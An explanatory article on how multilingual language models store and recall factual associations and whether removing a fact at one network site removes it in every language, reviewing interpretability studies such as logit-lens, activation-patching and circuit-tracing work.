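# How multilingual language models share facts across languages, and whether removing a fact at one site removes it in all of them

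## How a model recalls a fact, and what removing it at one site could mean

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages to predict how a text continues. Given "The capital of France is", it normally continues with "Paris"; given the Spanish "La capital de Francia es", with "París"; and given the Chinese "法国的首都是", with "巴黎". Researchers write the fact behind all three sentences as a triple of subject, relation and object, (France, capital, Paris), which isn't tied to any language. We can't tell from correct answers in three languages whether the network stores the fact once, once per language, or in some mixture of the two.

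The difference matters when someone wants to remove a fact, for instance because it is private or dangerous. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining without the unwanted text as the most principled remedy, but an expensive one for modern models. Localized removal is cheaper because it changes only one site in the network (a set of neurons, one layer's weight matrix, or a range of layers). The developer then checks, usually in English, that the model no longer gives the answer. The removal's reach is how far it also takes effect in other languages, such as Spanish or Chinese. Predicting reach requires some understanding of how recall works in a single language.

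### From tokens to an answer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector that the network holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer revises the state by addition. With $h_i^{(l)}$ for the state of token $i$ after layer $l$,

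$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the feed-forward layer (many papers write "MLP"). Attention carries information from one token to another. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. After the final layer, an output step compares the last token's state with every item in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and "Paris" comes out on top.

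In models that generate text from left to right, the state at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The state at "France" can contain information from "The capital of" but not from "is". In the Chinese sentence the country comes first, so the state at "法国" can't contain information from the word for "capital". In all three languages, the state at the last token has to combine the subject and the relation, because the model computes its prediction from that state.

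### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a lookup table with soft matches:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector for one token. Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a pattern, and $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well $x$ fits it. In the simplest case, the function $f$ turns negative scores into zero. The result, $f(x\cdot k_i)$, is the activation of neuron $i$, which sets how much of the row $v_i$ of the second matrix the layer adds to the token's state.

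In this reading, each $k_i$ is a key and each $v_i$ is its value. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use the same words for larger units. Their key is the whole list of activations that a subject such as "France" produces, and their value is the vector that the second matrix returns for that list. The larger sense is necessary for editing, because an edit has to change what the matrix returns for a whole key.

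Geva and her co-authors sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer English model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the training snippets that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as snippets ending in the same word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that scored highest for the layer as a whole was not the highest-scoring word for any single neuron in it. So if these layers store facts, they mostly store them as sums over many neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still calls the idea that these layers work as memories "one interpretation".

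### Three steps from subject to object

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed about 1,200 factual prompts through each of two English models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and proposed that the models recall a fact in three steps.

Recall begins at the last token of the subject, here "France". As this token passes through the early layers, the feed-forward layers add information related to France to its state, presumably including Paris. In GPT-2, the state for the subject "Iron Man" came to encode words like "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Zeroing the feed-forward contributions across ten early layers of GPT-2 reduced the share of such related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

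Next, the last token of the prompt, "is", receives the relation from "capital of" and, some layers later, the subject from "France". The team established this order by blocking the last token's attention to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words had its effect in earlier layers, and lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The relation also reached the last token before the subject in sentences with different word orders.

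Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts "Paris" from the information gathered at "France" and writes it into the last token's state. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The answer ranked only around 1,000th, on average, among the words that the subject's state favoured at that point, so plain copying would not explain this. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the team found a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) whose weights map the subject to the answer.

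So even in English, the link from France to Paris is stored partly in the early feed-forward layers and partly in the attention heads that extract it, and damage to either can stop the model from giving the answer. This split also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but finds recall more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based ones. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) finds that much of the English pattern recurs in multilingual models, with an extraction step that depends on the language.

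### Ways of looking inside

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the output step to a middle layer's hidden state as if the network ended there. With the Chinese prompt, it shows the layer at which "巴黎" overtakes the other candidates. The lens shows which words a hidden state ranks highest, but it cannot show that later layers use them. Geva and colleagues also caution in the 2023 paper that it is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

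Activation patching changes a model's hidden states instead of only reading them. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves the hidden state at "Italy", and copies it over the state at "France" in a run on "The capital of France is". If the model now answers "Rome", the copied state carried the identity of the country. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method traces only the difference between the two prompts. Patching between an English prompt and its translation therefore locates where the model handles language, and may entirely miss the components that recall the fact. They also distinguish two tests that readers often confuse. Copying a state from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to produce the answer, while copying a corrupted state into a normal run tests whether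 the answer depends on it. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting only one of them changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

Meng and colleagues located facts with a variant called causal tracing. It runs the model three times: with clean input, with random noise added to the subject's input vectors, and with noise again but a single internal state restored to its clean value. In GPT-2 XL, over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring one state at the last subject token, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. At that early site, feed-forward layers had a larger effect than attention (6.6 points against 1.6 at the peak), so the team inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject. However, *Towards Best Practices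 of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different corruption methods and metrics can lead to different conclusions.

A more serious limit of tracing is that it barely helps predict where an edit will work. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly and compared, layer by layer, how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit there replaced the fact. The correlation was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual editing site. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so an edit at one layer can presumably outweigh an answer added at another. A successful edit at a site is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored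 there.

The last tool is switching neurons off. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, scored each feed-forward neuron in BERT, an English model that fills in blanks, by its contribution to the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored high across most rewordings of a fact, about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. This shows that the neurons contribute to the answer, but not that they contain the fact or that the model fails without them. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that such interventions shift probabilities but have little effect on which answer the model ranks first. The same search also found single neurons for grammatical number, one for "this" and "that" and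 another for "these" and "those". They call the knowledge-neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and think that feed-forward weights hold patterns of word use. If they are right, switching off a pattern of English words need not affect Chinese at all. They also found that edits often fail to carry over to synonyms, which is discouraging, since a translation changes the wording much more than a synonym does.

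### Three arrangements and what each predicts

A developer might change one site in a model so that it no longer completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Whether the model should then also fail on the Spanish and Chinese versions of the prompt depends on how the network stores the fact.

In the simplest arrangement, all languages use one store. "France", "Francia" and "法国" then produce nearly the same key at the site, so removing the fact through English also removes it in the other languages.

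The network might instead have learned the fact from English, Spanish and Chinese text and stored a separate copy for each language in different neurons. Deleting the English copy would then leave the other two intact, and removing the fact completely would take one operation per language.

The remaining possibility is that languages share a core but each has its own input and output steps. Early layers turn "Francia" into a form the core can use, the core links the country to its capital, and late layers turn the result into a Spanish word. How many languages lose the fact then depends on which of these parts the developer targets.

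| Arrangement | Site of the removal | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store | The store | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Separate copies | The English copy | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Shared core | The core | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Shared core | The English way in or way out | Lost | Kept | Kept |

If a removal works in every language, the model may have a single store of the fact, or the removal may have damaged the shared core. If it works only in English, the model may have separate copies, or the removal may have damaged an English-only part outside an intact core; the result fits both equally well. Prompts that ask in one language and request an answer in another can help interpret the result. If the developer has cut the English route out of the core, an English question that requests a Spanish answer should still produce "París", while a Spanish question that requests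 an English answer should fail. Cutting the English route into the core should produce the opposite pattern, and should also make the model lose other facts about France in English, such as its currency.

Redundancy complicates any such test. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that do little until a researcher disables the main one, and then make up for part of the loss. If the model can use the English copy to answer a Spanish prompt, deleting the Spanish copy may change little, even in Spanish. Also, unless the model answered correctly in a language before the removal, a wrong answer afterward does not show that the removal reached that language. XGLM, one of the multilingual models that Fierro and colleagues tested, completed 1,812 facts correctly in English and 830 in Russian. How languages share a fact may differ from fact to fact within one model.

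### Suppression and erasure

The word "lost" in the table is also ambiguous, because a lost fact could be suppressed or erased. Suppression stops the model from stating a fact that it still stores, whereas erasure removes the information the model used to produce the statement. In both cases, a user who types the English prompt doesn't get "Paris".

Information theory makes the asymmetry plain. Let $S$ be the answer, $H$ the hidden states and $Y$ the output. Since the output depends on the answer only through the hidden states, the information that each carries about $S$ obeys

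$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;H)$$

An output with no trace of Paris does not limit how much information about Paris the hidden states can contain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives separate bounds for the information in the output and in the hidden states, and ties them to different parts of the network. The final decoding stage alone can make the output uninformative, while the information in the hidden states depends on the layers before that stage.

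*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows one way this can happen in a toy network. A unit with output $\max(0,\, w\cdot h + b)$ outputs zero once the bias $b$ is low enough, although $w\cdot h$ may still distinguish the inputs as well as before. Restoring an earlier value of $b$ partly exposed the hidden signal. The paper does not claim that unlearning in large language models (further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data) works the same way.

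Researchers disagree about what counts as erasing knowledge from a model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to block its output, and acknowledges that irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a behavioural criterion, under which knowledge is erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back while the weights stay fixed. Two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, meet that criterion, even though light further training can restore some of what they removed. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) gives a reason for a stricter criterion, because in that study the supposedly erased knowledge remained detectable in the weights and resurfaced after further training, even on unrelated data.

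Even the looser criterion is demanding for a multilingual model, because a question in Chinese is just another prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. If the model still answers "巴黎" (Paris) after the English removal, it still holds the fact by any standard. But that answer does not show whether the edit suppressed the fact or erased it. The developer may have blocked English access to a shared representation, or erased an English copy and left a separate Chinese one. Failure to answer in all three languages is also ambiguous, because blocking the fact in every language would look the same as erasing the shared representation. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a change confined to late, language-specific layers may leave the fact recoverable through another language, whereas a change to the shared representation would give a materially stronger guarantee.

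## The shared middle layers and their lean towards English

Removing a fact through English can also remove it in Chinese only if the edit changes something the model uses for both languages. Researchers have therefore looked for the depth at which prompts in different languages produce similar hidden states, and much of this work uses the logit lens.

For the Chinese prompt "法国的首都是", the lens turns the hidden state $h^{(l)}$ at the last token after layer $l$ into probabilities:

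$$P(t\mid h^{(l)}) = \frac{\exp(u_t\cdot h^{(l)})}{\sum_s \exp(u_s\cdot h^{(l)})}$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector that the output step uses to score token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This gives one set of probabilities per layer, so a researcher can compare "巴黎" with its English equivalent, "Paris", at each layer. If "Paris" has the higher probability in the middle layers and "巴黎" overtakes it only near the end, the model has reached a Chinese answer through states that resemble English ones.

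### What the lens shows in Llama-2

"Paris" would be a poor test word, because French and German spell it the same way. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using 139 Chinese words that are each a single token in the vocabulary of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and have a one-token English translation. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any that start with the same token as the English word. English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that is still about 2.6 billion tokens.

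The team gave the models three tasks. For translation, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese equivalents, and the model had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" ("flower", or "花" in Chinese). For repetition, it had to copy a Chinese word. The third, a cloze task, was to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about something that people often give as a gift and find in gardens.

On translation and cloze, the lens gave neither the Chinese word nor the English one any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply. The Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it, and shot up over the last five layers. This happened in all three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the largest, which has 80 layers, the team distinguished three phases:

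| Layers | Spread of the lens's predictions | Leading word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to an even spread over 32,000 tokens | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

The English phase was weaker in the repetition task, and for Chinese, the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose more or less together. The team's guess that tokenization explains this is plausible, since every Chinese test word was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The English phase seems to be shorter when a language has its own token for a word.

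### English words, or concepts that lean towards English

A popular interpretation is that the model translates the question into English, works out the answer in English, and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues quote a news report that the machine "thinks in English" and switches to Estonian at the last moment. If that were literally true, removing a fact from every language would be fairly easy. The model would use the English fact to answer a Chinese question about France, so deleting that fact would remove the Chinese answer as well.

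Wendler's team prefers another reading, in which the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, and English words merely lie closest to them. Their argument rests on how little of a middle state the output step uses. The output step scores a word by the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, so any part of the state at right angles to all the word vectors has no effect on the scores, although later layers can still use it. To measure how far a state lines up with the vocabulary, the team defined its token energy $E(h)$:

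$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat U h\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat U\hat U^{\top}\rVert_F^2}$$

The rows of $\hat U$ are the word vectors scaled to length one, and $v$ is the vocabulary size. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and the word vectors, and the denominator is the same average among the word vectors. In the 70B model, token energy stayed near 20% up to layer 70, then climbed to about 30% just as Chinese replaced English. There was no similar rise during the English phase, though we might expect one if the model had first produced the English word in the way it later produces the Chinese one.

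The softmax also makes a small lean look large. The ratio between the two words' probabilities is

$$\frac{P(\text{flower})}{P(\text{花})} = \exp\big(h\cdot(u_{\text{flower}} - u_{\text{花}})\big)$$

so the comparison depends on a single direction out of 8,192. A difference of 3 in the scores makes "flower" about twenty times as likely as "花". The team reports that hidden states have a length of about 90 and word vectors about 1.5. If the two word vectors are roughly at right angles, a cosine of less than 0.02 between the state and that direction is enough to produce the twentyfold difference. English can dominate the lens while most of the hidden state has nothing to do with the choice between English and Chinese.

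None of this disproves the translation reading. A state that contained an English word plus a lot of information about context and target language would also have low token energy. Wendler and his co-authors admit that they understand little about the structure of the concept space, and they still allow that English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". But on their reading, deleting a fact through English does not guarantee that it is deleted in Chinese, because the model need not use anything specifically English to process the Chinese prompt.

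### Which words pass through English

Single-word answers are an artificial test, since a model normally writes whole sentences. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write 720 sentences each from open-ended prompts and checked whether an English equivalent of each word appeared among the words the lens decoded. GPT-4o graded the matches from 1 to 5, and the researchers verified 100 of the grades by hand. A word counted as passing through English if it scored at least 4.

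In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English for "du" or "le". In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb. The same split held more widely. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and in Aya-23, a model built for 23 languages. So the models do not seem to draft the sentence in English and then translate it, since a draft would contain articles and prepositions too. I would not lean on this too hard, though, because

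 articles and prepositions seldom have one fixed English equivalent, and the grader may have missed some.

The amount of English also depended on the model. For Mandarin the shares were:

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 (English) | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5, without Chinese | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8, without Chinese | 55% |
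| Aya-23-35B | 23, with Chinese | 41% |

Models trained on more languages tended to use less English in their middle layers. This pattern doesn't explain why Mixtral passed more words through English than Llama, since French and German are main training languages for both. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less room for separate representations, but Aya-23 has half of Llama's parameters and used the least English of the four models.

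For factual recall, the split between kinds of words matters more than the exact percentages, because the subject and object of a fact are usually nouns or names, the kinds of words that lean towards English.

### Steering, and facts in two languages

The same team also tested the lean towards English using steering instead of the lens. Steering adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state while the model writes, $h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. To push a model towards a topic such as animals, the researchers took its average state on sentences about animals and subtracted its average state on other sentences. They used a second vector to push it towards the desired output language. They counted steering as successful when the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent.

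Topic vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even better than vectors from the output language when the output was in French or Mandarin. Schut and colleagues conclude that the space is centred on English, because in a neutral space every language's vectors should work equally well. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned English best, so English sentences give the cleanest estimate of a concept that all the languages share. The vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For vectors of equal length, that puts roughly 64% of the squared length ($0.8^2$) in a common direction.

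Their last experiments tested facts, using prompts about countries' capitals. Causal tracing pointed to similar layers in every language they tried, with one peak at the subject and another later. But a layer contains thousands of neurons, so two languages could use the same layer without sharing any neurons.

The team then mixed the hidden states of a Dutch and an English prompt about Canada:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

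If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, the mixture keeps the whole Ottawa part and blends only the languages. The models still named the right city, with accuracy generally between that of the two languages, and they answered most readily in English. These results fit a shared representation of the fact, but they would also fit two separate representations of Ottawa, because the mixture would contain some of each and either portion might be enough to produce the answer.

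### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are sentences in two languages, sums, computer code, pictures or sounds. They borrow the name from a neuroscience theory about a brain region that combines meaning from different senses.

Their basic test compares an English sentence $a$ with its Chinese translation $b$ and an unrelated Chinese sentence $c$, and asks whether

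$$\mathrm{sim}(h_a, h_b) > \mathrm{sim}(h_a, h_c)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the last token. The comparison with $c$ is necessary because a cosine in thousands of dimensions is hard to interpret alone. Over 5,260 professionally translated pairs, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The test doesn't involve the output vocabulary, so any bias of the logit lens towards English cannot have produced the result.

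The lens showed a similar pattern on ordinary text. When Llama-3 processed 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, its states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself.

To test whether the model uses these similar states or whether they are only a by-product of training, the team intervened on them. They took the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it in a middle layer while Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The sentiment of the continuation shifted in the intended direction, usually with little loss of fluency, and English words worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones. Schut and colleagues had found that English vectors worked clearly better, but their test was stricter because it required a specific word to appear, not just a change in sentiment.

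An arithmetic example shows that such a change can affect later computation. The model would normally complete "4=1+" with "3", but Wu and colleagues added a vector built from English number words to make it write "2" instead. With the vector at its best strength, the model then added "+1" in over 90% of cases, which made the equation correct. These experiments show that the shared states affect what the model writes in other languages. However, they involve sentiment and small sums, and a model could share those while storing the capital of France separately for each language.

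### How much of the English comes from the lens

The lens can only return words from the output vocabulary, and it ranks them using an output step trained on final-layer states. It therefore returns words even when a middle-layer state represents a concept in a form that no word expresses, and in a model trained mostly on English, those words may well be English.

A common correction is the tuned lens, which learns a separate linear adjustment for each layer so that the layer's states better predict the final state. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided it because, for a Chinese prompt, the adjustment learns to turn whatever the middle layer contains into the final Chinese output, which would hide any English phase.

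*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared both lenses with a method that bypasses the vocabulary. For each layer, the method fits one cluster of hidden states per language and calculates which cluster a new state most probably belongs to. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens assigned the most probability to English, while the tuned lens and the clusters favoured the language of the question for the same states. The gap between the ordinary lens and the clusters was especially wide between half and three-quarters of the way through the network.

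The English lean may still be real. Even by the cluster method, Aya-23 went through a temporary phase in which many states lay closest to the English cluster. The clusters are also biased, because the researchers fitted them to text in each input language, and traces of that language can persist in a state that has started to encode something else. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell which method, if any, best reflects the model's computation, since nobody can observe a "latent language" directly.

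Comparisons that keep the method fixed and change the model are easier to interpret. In translation tasks without English on either side, the ordinary lens showed strong competition from English in Llama-2, weaker competition in Aya-23, and the weakest in Apertus, another multilingual model. *OpenSeal* (2026) used a Chinese cloze task to track two 7B models through training and found an English phase around layer 24 in both. English probabilities were generally lower in the version with multilingual training data than in the one that used only parallel translations. A fault in the lens alone would not easily produce these differences, so some of the lean towards English probably comes from the models themselves.

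### Models with less English, and circuit tracing

The evidence suggests that sharing in the middle layers does not depend on English. Wu and colleagues ran the lens on Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, and found that its middle layers looked Chinese when it read English text. Schut and colleagues cite a similar result by Zhong and colleagues for two models with heavy Japanese training. In BLOOM, which has a fairly balanced training mixture, no language dominated the middle layers, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Translations still had similar hidden states in BLOOM, so a model can evidently share its middle layers across languages without a pivot language that the lens can read.

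Circuit tracing, a different method, also supports this. Researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then build a graph showing how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, when the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These led to a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. Larger models shared a greater proportion of their features across languages.

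Nobody outside Anthropic can vary the training data of Claude. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, therefore trained small models from scratch, with 12 layers, about 178 million parameters and five languages. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one further model saw only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature $f$, they calculated the share $p_l(f)$ of its active text samples that came from language $l$, and used the entropy of those shares as a multilingual score:

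$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

After rescaling, a feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and a feature that responds equally to all of them scores 1. In every mixture, the score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle layers a fundamental property of the architecture. That claim seems too strong for a result from small models of one design, especially since the curve was absent in their four-layer models. The training mixture also had some influence, as the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased.

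Their work also suggests why the lens might find English in a neutral state. A few features in the last layers, active on a large share of a language's tokens, largely determine the output language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's could push the model towards answering in the second language, although a perfect switch usually took further changes. Dominant languages had fewer such features. Following Lindsey and colleagues, they suggest that English is a default output that needs less explicit selection. If so, a middle state may read as English partly because the later layers have not yet selected another language.

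### What a shared middle says about storage

Facts are stored in the weights, which produce the hidden states, so similar hidden states in two languages can come from separate copies of a fact. In the key-value formula for feed-forward layers, each neuron adds its value $v_i$ to the state in proportion to its activation. Suppose that neuron 1 responds to "France", neuron 2 responds to "法国", and their values are nearly identical. Both the English and Chinese states will then be pushed towards Paris, but deleting neuron 1 will remove the fact only in English.

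The reverse is also possible. Suppose that the two incoming states differ only in a language part:

$$x_{\text{en}} = c + \ell_{\text{en}}, \qquad x_{\text{zh}} = c + \ell_{\text{zh}}$$

A neuron whose key $k$ is orthogonal to both language parts has the same activation, $f(k\cdot c)$, in either language. One store then serves both languages, even though the cluster method would easily separate the two states.

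Recall may also begin before the shared middle layers. Wendler's team read the model's state at the last token of the prompt, where English words appeared about halfway through the network. In the English models that Geva and colleagues studied, recall began earlier, when the first layers added related information at the subject's position. Harrasse and colleagues found that these early layers are mostly language-specific. A model may therefore use partly different weights to retrieve information about France from Spanish and Chinese prompts, with the two processes converging only afterwards.

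Stopping the later layers from using the shared representation of Paris should prevent the model from giving the answer in any language. But this would suppress the fact rather than remove it, because the earlier weights that produced the representation would still be intact. To find out whether languages also share those weights, researchers have to intervene on individual steps of recall, for instance by patching hidden states between languages to separate the concept from the language.

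## Which steps of recall are shared and which belong to one language

Patching between languages can show whether a hidden state specifies a concept, an output language, or both. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it to study translation in Llama-2 7B. In one prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in another, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Both prompts began with five worked examples and ended with an opening quotation mark, after which the model had to write the answer. They copied the state at that last token from the German–Italian prompt into the French–Chinese one, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

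| Layer of the copied state | Typical output | What came from the German–Italian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The language and the concept |

By layer 12, the last token's state specified Italian as the output language but did not yet specify the concept "book". The later layers therefore still got the concept "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt, and the model output the Italian word for it.

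The team also changed the concept while keeping the language, this time by copying states at the word to be translated, in a chosen layer and all later ones. The model wrote the Chinese word for "book" if the copying began at layer 15 or earlier.

### One concept or several

These results still allow two explanations. The model might represent the book in a form common to all languages, or it might represent a German-specific "Buch" and have a separate translation step for every pair of languages. Dumas and his co-authors distinguished the two by averaging states across languages. As with the mixture of Dutch and English states about Canada, the average preserves the concept if concept and language are separate parts of the state; otherwise, averaging should corrupt the concept and the model should translate it badly.

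When Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states from prompts with five different input languages, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement does not come from averaging alone. They compare it to a majority vote, in which words from several languages make up for one that maps poorly onto the concept. The gain also appeared in five other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya-23.

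One weakness is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so the average included a state for the word the model had to write. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They averaged states from translation prompts that contained no English, then had Llama-2 define the concept in English. The definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when prompted directly, which supports the idea of a shared concept. However, the test words were everyday nouns for things that are easy to picture. Translating "lemon" requires the model to match two names for one thing, whereas naming the capital of France requires it to link two different things.

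### The same method on facts

Fierro and colleagues used patching to study factual recall in XGLM and EuroLLM, which generate text from left to right, and in mT5, which has an encoder that reads the whole prompt and a separate decoder that writes the answer. They covered ten languages besides English and kept only facts that the model completed correctly. This left very few examples in some languages, such as Japanese, where XGLM completed only 6 of 1,790 correctly.

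The experiments copied the last token's state from an English prompt into another prompt at the same layer, varying what the two prompts had in common.

In the same-language test, the team copied the state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". Without the copied state, the model answers "German". An answer of "Berlin" would mean that the copied state contained the relation (capital) but not yet the object, so the model looked up the capital of the country in the receiving prompt. "Paris" would mean that the state already contained the object. In all three models, a range of layers produced answers like "Berlin", and later layers produced answers like "Paris".

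In the same-relation case, the state from "France's capital is" was inserted into "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"), where the normal answer is "Berlín". Getting the English spelling "Berlin" instead would show that the state specified the output language before it contained the object. Getting "París" would show that the state contained the object before it specified a language.

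The state from "France's capital is" was inserted into a Spanish prompt about the same subject, "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"), where the normal answer is "francés". The answer "París" would show that the state contained the relation but not the output language, while "French" would show that it contained the output language but not the relation.

The table below gives the shares of such answers for Spanish and Russian. Its column headings use the Spanish example, and the team left out cases in which the two languages spell the answer the same way.

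| Model and language | Same relation: "Berlin" | Same relation: "París" | Same subject: "París" | Same subject: "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, Spanish | 26.0% | 0.7% | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| XGLM, Russian | 51.4% | 2.2% | 64.8% | 4.1% |
| EuroLLM, Spanish | 34.2% | 5.0% | 41.7% | 2.8% |
| EuroLLM, Russian | 63.5% | 4.6% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
| mT5, Spanish | 21.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| mT5, Russian | 36.1% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

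In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token usually received the relation first, then the output language, and finally the object. This conclusion requires both cross-language patching experiments. When the subject is the same, an output of "París" could also mean that the copied state already contained the city in a language-independent form. But such a state would also have produced "París" in the same-relation experiment, which rarely happened.

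Fierro and colleagues describe the last token's state as a function vector, meaning that it works like an instruction. Before the model extracts the object, this instruction amounts to "name the capital, in English", and later layers apply it to whichever country the prompt mentions. An instruction built from an English prompt often worked on the Spanish word "Alemania", so the state computed at that word must have been in a form the English instruction could use. They conclude that the subject and relation are largely independent of language, but that extracting the object depends on it.

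The sharing varied by language. In EuroLLM, the proportion of answers like "Berlin" ranged from 11.5% for Japanese to 75.7% for Korean. For Vietnamese, the same-subject experiment in EuroLLM slightly favoured the opposite order (8.0% against 3.9%), but it covered only about 100 cases. The copied state always came from English, so the results do not show whether an instruction built from Korean would work on a Spanish subject.

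### Extraction in the late layers

In the English models that Geva and colleagues studied, attention did most of the extraction. To test whether this holds for other languages, Fierro's team applied the logit lens to the update that each attention or feed-forward layer adds at the last token. They counted an update as an extraction when its top word was the model's final answer.

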